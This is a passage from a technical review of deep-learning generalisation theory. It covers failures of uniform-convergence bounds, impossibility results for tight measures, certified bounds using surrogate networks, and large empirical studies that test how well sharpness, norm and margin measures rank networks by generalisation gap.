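Peeling and covering produce uniform-convergence bounds, which hold for all functions in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds can increase as data are added. They trained fully connected networks on increasingly large subsets of MNIST, each time until nearly all training points had reached a fixed margin. The test error fell, but the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues rose. With more data, the weights moved further from their starting values and the norms grew. If the norm term grows in proportion to the number of training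 points n, for example, dividing it by √n leaves a bound that grows as √n.

A tighter analysis of the norms might fix this, but Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed cases in which no uniform-convergence bound can work, even if it only has to cover the functions that training returns for nearly all training sets.

The simplest case is a linear classifier. Each input consists of a signal, which is a fixed vector multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), and a very high-dimensional random noise vector. One step of gradient descent from zero produces a weight vector proportional to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Suppose the signal adds 4 to the score of the correct label.

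- The noise in a new example is almost perpendicular to all the noise stored in the weights, so the score is about 4 and the prediction is correct.
- The noise in a training example is itself part of the weights. If it adds 32, the score is 36.
- If we reverse the noise in that training example, the score becomes 4 − 32 = −28, and the prediction is wrong.

The reversed examples are exactly as probable as the original ones, so they form an equally likely training set. The classifier has almost no error on new data but 100% error on this set. Any uniform bound on the difference between the two errors must therefore be close to 100%, even though the classifier generalises almost perfectly. Nagarajan and Kolter observed similar behaviour in a wide ReLU network trained to separate two concentric spheres.

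In this construction, the error is higher on the reversed training set than on new data, so the argument doesn't rule out a bound that limits only how far the error on new data exceeds the training error. But the usual Rademacher theorem limits the difference in both directions with the same complexity term, so it is vacuous here. The constructions show that good generalisation is possible where this method of proof fails completely, but they don't prove that ordinary image classifiers behave this way.

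### When no measure can be tight

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no bound computed from the training set and the trained network is uniformly tight for overparameterised networks. A uniformly tight bound is close to the true error for all training algorithms and all data distributions. The result covers bounds based on norms, margins, sharpness and Jacobians measured on the training data.

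Suppose a two-class network fits all its training labels. Its predictions might also be right for every other input, making its error zero, or the labels of the other inputs might be coin flips, making its error about 50%. The training set and the network can be identical in both cases, so the bound must have the same value. If it is valid in the second case, it is about 50 percentage points too high in the first. This problem arises when the model class is so rich that the two cases cannot be told apart from the training data.

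A bound may also use knowledge of the training algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues prove that such a bound cannot be uniformly tight if the algorithm learns certain distributions well in the overparameterised setting.

These theorems cover all distributions, of which natural images are a small part. A measure could be tight for real data and fail on artificial distributions, but its validity would then depend on an assumption about the data. *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2024), a later paper by the same group, proves that tight bounds exist for algorithms whose loss is sufficiently stable. Otherwise, distinguishing the two cases requires additional data.

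### Non-vacuous certificates

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report a bound that needs no extra labels or assumptions about the network. They divide the input space into 200 regions and add to the training error a term that depends on how many training images fall into each region. For 30 networks trained on ImageNet, with up to 645 million parameters, the best division gave bounds of 30% to 46%, compared with test errors of 12% to 30%.

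The added term doesn't depend on the network, and with the simplest division it is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks. A bound of this form cannot be valid for networks fitted to the data. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network had a training error of 4.8% on random ImageNet labels. Adding 36.65 points gives a bound of about 41%, but with 1,000 classes the error on new random labels is 99.9%. The proof replaces the trained network with a fixed one and later averages over the possible networks. It wrongly assumes that the training examples are still independent draws from the original distribution once we know which network they produced.

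Than and Phan also report that one component of their more general bound had a correlation of 0.986 with test error across six networks. They computed this component on the labelled ImageNet validation set as a weighted sum of each network's errors in the 200 regions, so a high correlation with test error is to be expected.

Bazinet and colleagues obtain valid guarantees by using additional data. Alongside the target network, they train a surrogate, a second network for which a good bound is available. The target can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree, so

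error of the target ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement.

Measuring the disagreement takes fresh inputs but no labels. The table gives the resulting bounds on the target's error, which hold with 99% probability.

| How the surrogate gets its bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compressed to a short description | 3.45% | 35.06% |
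| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Determined by a few selected training examples | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| *Actual test error of the target* | *0.50%* | *5.84%* |

The best guarantee comes from the random subset, where the remaining labelled examples are an ordinary test set and the result doesn't depend on the surrogate's complexity. None of the bounds depends on the target's complexity. They would also hold for a lookup table that gave the same predictions, so they certify the network's performance but don't explain it.

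When labels are available, a direct test is better. The set used to measure disagreement on CIFAR-10 contained about 9,000 images, and with labels for them, a standard test-set bound would put the target's error below about 7.4%.

Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds could explain more, because they show that a simple function performs well, but in these experiments the simplicity belongs mainly to the last stage of training. The compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 first trained on half of the training set, and the bound covers only a later update of about 0.03 kilobytes. Bazinet and colleagues note that this update improved the network only marginally, if at all. The PAC-Bayes surrogate first trained on 60% or 70% of the data, after which its KL divergence was only 1.62. So most of what these networks had learned was already in the starting point, whose complexity the bounds leave out.

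The compression approach also gave bounds for two language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The loss in this experiment could not exceed 0.18. For DistilBERT, the bound was 0.059 and the test loss 0.012. For GPT-2, the bound was 0.152, only slightly below the maximum, although its test loss was 0.010.

Disagreement between two networks can also limit the difference in their error, even when neither has a useful bound of its own. Bazinet and colleagues used this to check the effect of storing DistilBERT and GPT-2 at 4 bits per weight. For the better 4-bit version of each model, they guaranteed that its error on new data would differ from the original's by at most about 2 percentage points.

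## Do the measures predict which networks generalise?

A bound can be far too large and still rank networks correctly. If a bound were always 10²⁰ times the true generalisation gap, it would guarantee nothing, but the network with the smaller bound would still have the smaller gap. Several large studies have therefore ignored the size of the bounds and tested only how they rank networks.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

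The basic tool is again Kendall's rank correlation, τ, the share of pairs of networks that a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. A τ of −0.5 means the measure orders only 25% of pairs correctly.

A measure can reach a high τ by tracking only one strong influence on generalisation. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, consider a measure that ranks networks by depth alone and orders networks of equal depth at random. It would reach a τ of 0.362 on their networks.

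They therefore add a score based on varying one hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate) at a time. To score a measure on dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, they take groups of networks that differ only in their dropout rate, compute τ within each group and average over the groups. Ψ is the mean of these averages over all the hyperparameters. The measure based only on depth does well on one hyperparameter and no better than chance on the others, so its Ψ is just 0.11.

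### Ten thousand convolutional networks

Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared over 40 measures. Their main results come from 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss reached 0.01. If they had trained every network for the same number of steps, some would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap.

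| Measure | τ, all pairs | Ψ, one hyperparameter at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.559 | −0.482 |
| Spectral bound, with margin | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.297 | 0.117 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.078 | 0.154 |
| Path norm, with squared weights | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Gradient variance after one epoch | 0.070 | 0.098 |
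| Gradient variance at the end | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| *True gap plus random noise of 0.02* | *0.714* | *0.487* |

The spectral measures did worse than guessing. The spectral bound had a τ of −0.537, which means it put about 77% of pairs in the wrong order, and its correlation was negative for each of the seven hyperparameters.

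Depth explains part of this failure. Deeper networks generalised better in this collection, but a product over more layers tends to be larger. Jiang and colleagues also tried a version that, for a network of depth d, takes the d-th root of the squared product and multiplies it by d. This changed the correlation for depth from −0.909 to 0.909. The other six correlations were all negative and did not change, because networks of equal depth keep their order. The lowest of these was −0.724, for dropout, because more dropout usually reduced the generalisation gap but increased the norms.

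The sharpness measures did best. For the best one, each weight can change by up to a fixed fraction of its size, and the measure is how large that fraction can be before the most harmful change raises the training error to 10%. Its Ψ is higher than that of the true gap with noise of two percentage points added, but the noisy gap is a weak baseline for Ψ, because networks that differ in one setting often have similar gaps, and this much noise is then enough to reverse their order. Over all pairs, the noisy gap predicted the order much better than the sharpness measure did.

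Gradient variance measures how much the loss gradient with respect to the weights differs between examples, so it is closely related to the trace of the centred gradient covariance S. At the end of training, it correlated positively with the generalisation gap for every hyperparameter. After the first epoch, it barely predicted the gap, mainly because its correlation for depth was −0.517.

The appendix tables also include an "input grad norm", the study's closest measure to the input trace, although it is unclear from the tables whether this is the gradient of the loss or of the network's output. Over five repetitions on CIFAR-10, it had a τ of 0.384 and a Ψ of 0.337, and it correlated positively with the gap for all seven hyperparameters. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, its τ rose to 0.636, but its Ψ was only 0.217. It ordered SVHN networks of different depth almost perfectly (0.996),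 but its correlations for batch size, optimiser, weight decay and width were close to zero.

### When the worst case counts

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) evaluates each measure by its worst result, because an average can hide a complete failure. A measure that is right in 99 situations and always wrong in the hundredth has an average error of 1%, but a theory that implied such a measure would be partly wrong.

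They use "environment" to mean a pair of hyperparameter settings that differ in one respect, such as two layers versus three. They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each setting, which gives 100 pairs of networks per environment. The sign-error is the share of these pairs for which the measure predicts the wrong direction of change, with more weight on pairs whose generalisation gaps differ more. Guessing by coin flip would give a sign-error of about 50% in every environment.

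All 24 measures they tested had a sign-error of 100% in at least one environment. By this standard, none was better than a coin flip. The result covers about 1.6 million comparisons on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the failures differ by the setting that changed:

- **Training-set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew. Some based on Frobenius norms rose instead, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
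- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most environments. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when depth went from three layers to four and failed completely from four to five.
- **Width.** Widening the networks barely changed the gap. Only 328 of 4,000 environments had differences larger than the random variation between training runs, and every measure failed in some of those.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better here than the others.

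Judging a measure by its worst case is a severe test with so many environments, because a single failure is enough to give it a bad score. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also report how measures do in 90% of the environments, and on SVHN alone some were quite reliable by that standard. Their average results also differ from those of Jiang and colleagues. For depth on CIFAR-10, they found no measure that did much better than chance, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several that worked well. Most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout and those in the later one did not, so a measure's success can depend on which networks are trained.

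### The prediction competition

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, invited others to propose better measures. Entrants to the competition, Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL), received trained networks and their training data, and had to rank the networks by generalisation gap. One of the eight tasks contained 96 convolutional networks with test accuracies between 67% and 86% on CIFAR-10. Four tasks stayed hidden until the end, so entrants could not tune their measures to them.

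The score was conditional mutual information, which *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) explains. One groups networks that share the values of two hyperparameters, then calculates how much their order by the measure reveals about their order by generalisation gap within those groups. The final score is the lowest over all choices of two hyperparameters. It ignores direction, so a measure that always orders networks backwards scores as well as one that always orders them correctly.

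Some entries modified margins measured at hidden layers. The winning team also developed several predictors from the networks' internal representations, according to *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023). *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) notes that none of the winners relied on a theoretical generalisation bound. *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020), which describes an entry based on resistance to noise, found that the most predictive measure changed from task to task.

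Mouton later tested margins, the distances from inputs to the decision boundary, on the same tasks. They often correlated only weakly with test performance, but predicted it better when he restricted the search for the boundary to a limited number of principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. These constrained margins were generally more predictive than other margin measures and outperformed other recent complexity measures on the benchmark. The improvement fits Thomas and colleagues' objection that the input trace gives equal weight to directions in which real data hardly vary.

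An even simpler approach is to measure a network's accuracy on synthetic test data. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) did this with images from a generative network trained to imitate the data, and beat the top three teams by a large margin on the tasks with CIFAR-10 or VGG-like networks. But *Input margins can predict generalization too* notes that this accuracy does not connect generalisation to any property of the classifier. It is useful for choosing a network, but not for explaining why that network generalises better.

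### Sharpness and complexity as a pair

Predicting generalisation may take more than one number. PAC-Bayes bounds contain two quantities, the loss under weight noise and the divergence from the prior, and a network could do well on one but badly on the other. Jiang and colleagues tested formulas that combine sharpness with a weight norm and found that removing the norm made little difference. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspect that these fixed formulas lost information, so they keep the two quantities separate in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*

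Their test compares two networks only if one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than the other. That network should have the smaller generalisation gap, and the Pareto contradiction rate is the share of comparable pairs in which it has the larger one. Suppose networks A, B and C have sharpness and complexity of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and gaps of 10, 15 and 12 points. All three pairs are comparable, but only B and C contradict the expected order, so the rate is 33%. A fourth network at (4, 0.5) would add no comparable pairs, because it is sharper but less complex than each of the others.

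Cheng and colleagues form sixteen pairs from four sharpness measures and four complexity measures. The sharpness measures are the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, each in two versions. One uses exact second derivatives, and the other perturbs the weights by a finite amount and measures how much the loss rises. Both versions scale each weight's perturbation by the weight's size, so rescaling layers does not affect them. The finite-perturbation version of the trace typically uses noise about half as large as each weight.

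The complexity measures are the length of the weight vector, the path norm, the product of spectral norms and a function norm. The path norm and the product of spectral norms are adjusted for depth. The function norm is the size of the logits on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's average logit. Like the Fisher–Rao norm, it depends only on the function the network computes.

For each architecture, they varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept between 24 and 58 networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. The table gives the contradiction rates for four of the sixteen pairs. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent unless otherwise marked in the table. AdamW is a variant of the Adam optimiser.

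| Networks | Hessian trace and spectral product | Finite trace and spectral product | Hessian trace and function norm | Finite trace and function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 54.0% | 14.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13 | 53.6% | 21.0% | 8.2% | 2.8% |
| ResNet-18, no batch normalisation | 80.6% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13, no batch normalisation | 69.1% | 3.4% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | 42.2% | 12.7% | 44.1% | 3.6% |
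| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 47.4% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100, no batch normalisation | 53.0% | 38.5% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100, AdamW | – | – | 40.6% | 9.4% |

For ResNet-18, replacing the spectral product with the function norm cuts the rate of contradictions from 54.0%, slightly worse than chance, to 1.2%. However, the two percentages cover different sets of network pairs, whose sizes can be worked out from the error rates that Cheng and colleagues report for single measures. The 30 networks form 435 pairs. Used alone, the Hessian trace ordered 241 of them wrongly (55.4%) and the function norm 112 (25.7%), a total of 353 errors. Each pair on which the two measures disagree adds one error to this total, while each comparable pair, on which they agree, adds either two or none. The total is therefore consistent with a rate of 1.2% only if there were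 about 84 comparable pairs, with one contradiction among them. The same calculation gives about 225 comparable pairs for the Hessian trace and the spectral product.

It also shows that the finite trace is better than the table suggests. With the function norm, its error rate for ResNet-18 is slightly higher, 1.5% instead of 1.2%, but it makes a prediction for about 273 pairs and gets four wrong. A linear formula in the two measures also explains 95% of the variance in the gap, instead of 48%.

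### Why larger perturbations help

Finite perturbations improve prediction in most settings, often by a very large amount. For VGG-13 without batch normalisation, replacing the Hessian trace with the finite trace lowered the contradiction rate from 61.0% to 3.0% when the complexity measure was the length of the weight vector. Using the largest eigenvalue instead of the trace changed the results much less. For ResNet-18 trained with AdamW, the Hessian trace and the function norm lost almost all their predictive power, and using the finite trace restored it.

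Saturation is a likely reason. All these networks fit their training data with great confidence, so the second derivatives of the cross-entropy loss are close to zero even when small changes to the weights change the logits a lot. Larger noise changes the weights enough to change the loss. If this is right, the weight trace of the logits, which doesn't saturate, might also predict generalisation better than the Hessian trace, but Cheng and colleagues did not test it.

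The function norm may succeed partly because they define the generalisation gap as the difference in loss, not in error rate. This favours measures that grow with the logits, as it may have done in the experiments of Forouzesh and colleagues. Repeating the function norm comparison with error rates would show how much the result depends on this definition.

### Pooled networks and the WideResNet exception

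Cheng and colleagues also pooled networks from different settings. For the 152 CIFAR-10 networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the finite trace and the function norm together had a contradiction rate of 2.1%. Replacing the function norm with the length of the weight vector raised the rate to 29.9%, although the rate with weight length was between 3.0% and 6.0% within each of the four architectures. The function norm evidently does better on the pooled networks because it is based on logits, which are comparable across architectures, unlike weight vectors. Adding networks trained with AdamW raised the rate for the function norm to 6.6%.

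A pool of six settings from both datasets had a rate of 2.7% with the function norm. This is weaker evidence than it seems. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so its networks probably have larger loss gaps, and a measure that only distinguished the two datasets would order many of the pairs correctly. The pool also includes the WideResNets without batch normalisation, for which the same two measures contradict the expected order in 31.3% of comparable pairs. Those networks supply only about 4% of all pairs, so the pooled rate stays low despite their failure.

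None of the sixteen pairs explains these WideResNets well. The lowest rate is 27.7%, hardly better than the 29.1% for the function norm alone, and finite perturbations do not help. With batch normalisation, the same architecture has rates below 2%. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better versions of the two measures would be enough or whether a third factor is missing.

The input trace is not among their eight measures. The spectral product is an upper bound on the input Jacobian, but it is usually far larger, so its failure is weak evidence about the Jacobian. The main large-scale evidence for the input Jacobian therefore still comes from the survey of fully connected networks by Novak and colleagues and the results for the input gradient norm in the appendix of Jiang and colleagues.

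### Penalties and predictors

A quantity can be worth penalising during training and still predict generalisation poorly, and Cheng and colleagues treat these as separate questions. Penalising the quantity is useful if adding it to the loss improves a network otherwise trained the same way. It is a good predictor if lower values go with smaller generalisation gaps across many networks, including ones trained in different ways.

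Weight decay penalises the squared length of the weight vector. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, when two networks differed only in weight decay, the one with more of it had the smaller generalisation gap in about 87% of cases. Yet across all networks, the squared length had a τ of only 0.073 with the gap. One reason is that dropout reduced the gap while lengthening the weight vector. Another is that rescaling the weights can change their length without changing the function the network computes.

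Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why a measure may still matter even if penalising it does not improve generalisation. The penalty may make the loss so hard to minimise that training fails to lower the measure. Alternatively, training may already keep the measure low without a penalty, as implicit gradient regularisation does with the loss gradient, so an explicit penalty adds nothing.

### Correlation and cause

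Even a strong correlation does not show that a measure affects generalisation. A higher learning rate might reduce the generalisation gap by lowering sharpness, or it might lower both independently, and either would produce the same correlation. Comparing networks that differ in only one hyperparameter removes the influence of the others, but the one that changed could still affect the measure and the gap independently.

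The hyperparameters are themselves good predictors. Jiang and colleagues ranked networks using common rules of thumb, for example that more dropout, more depth or a higher learning rate reduces the generalisation gap. The correlations for the seven hyperparameters average 0.59, compared with 0.516 for the best sharpness measure. A measure could therefore score well just by reflecting a network's hyperparameters.

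Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine, a classical linear classifier, to show that a valid bound on error can depend on a quantity that does not cause the error. The method finds the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct class. If the two classes are far apart, a short vector is enough, and the classifier also makes few errors on new data. A bound that grows with the vector's length is then valid and may be close to the true error. But doubling the vector after training doubles the bound without changing any prediction. The length predicts the error only if it is left unchanged after training, because it then reflects how well the data separate.

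The input trace of the logits fails the same test, because it also grows with the scale of the outputs. Dividing by the squared margin removes this dependence on scale, but the ratio could still be a by-product of how well the classes separate.
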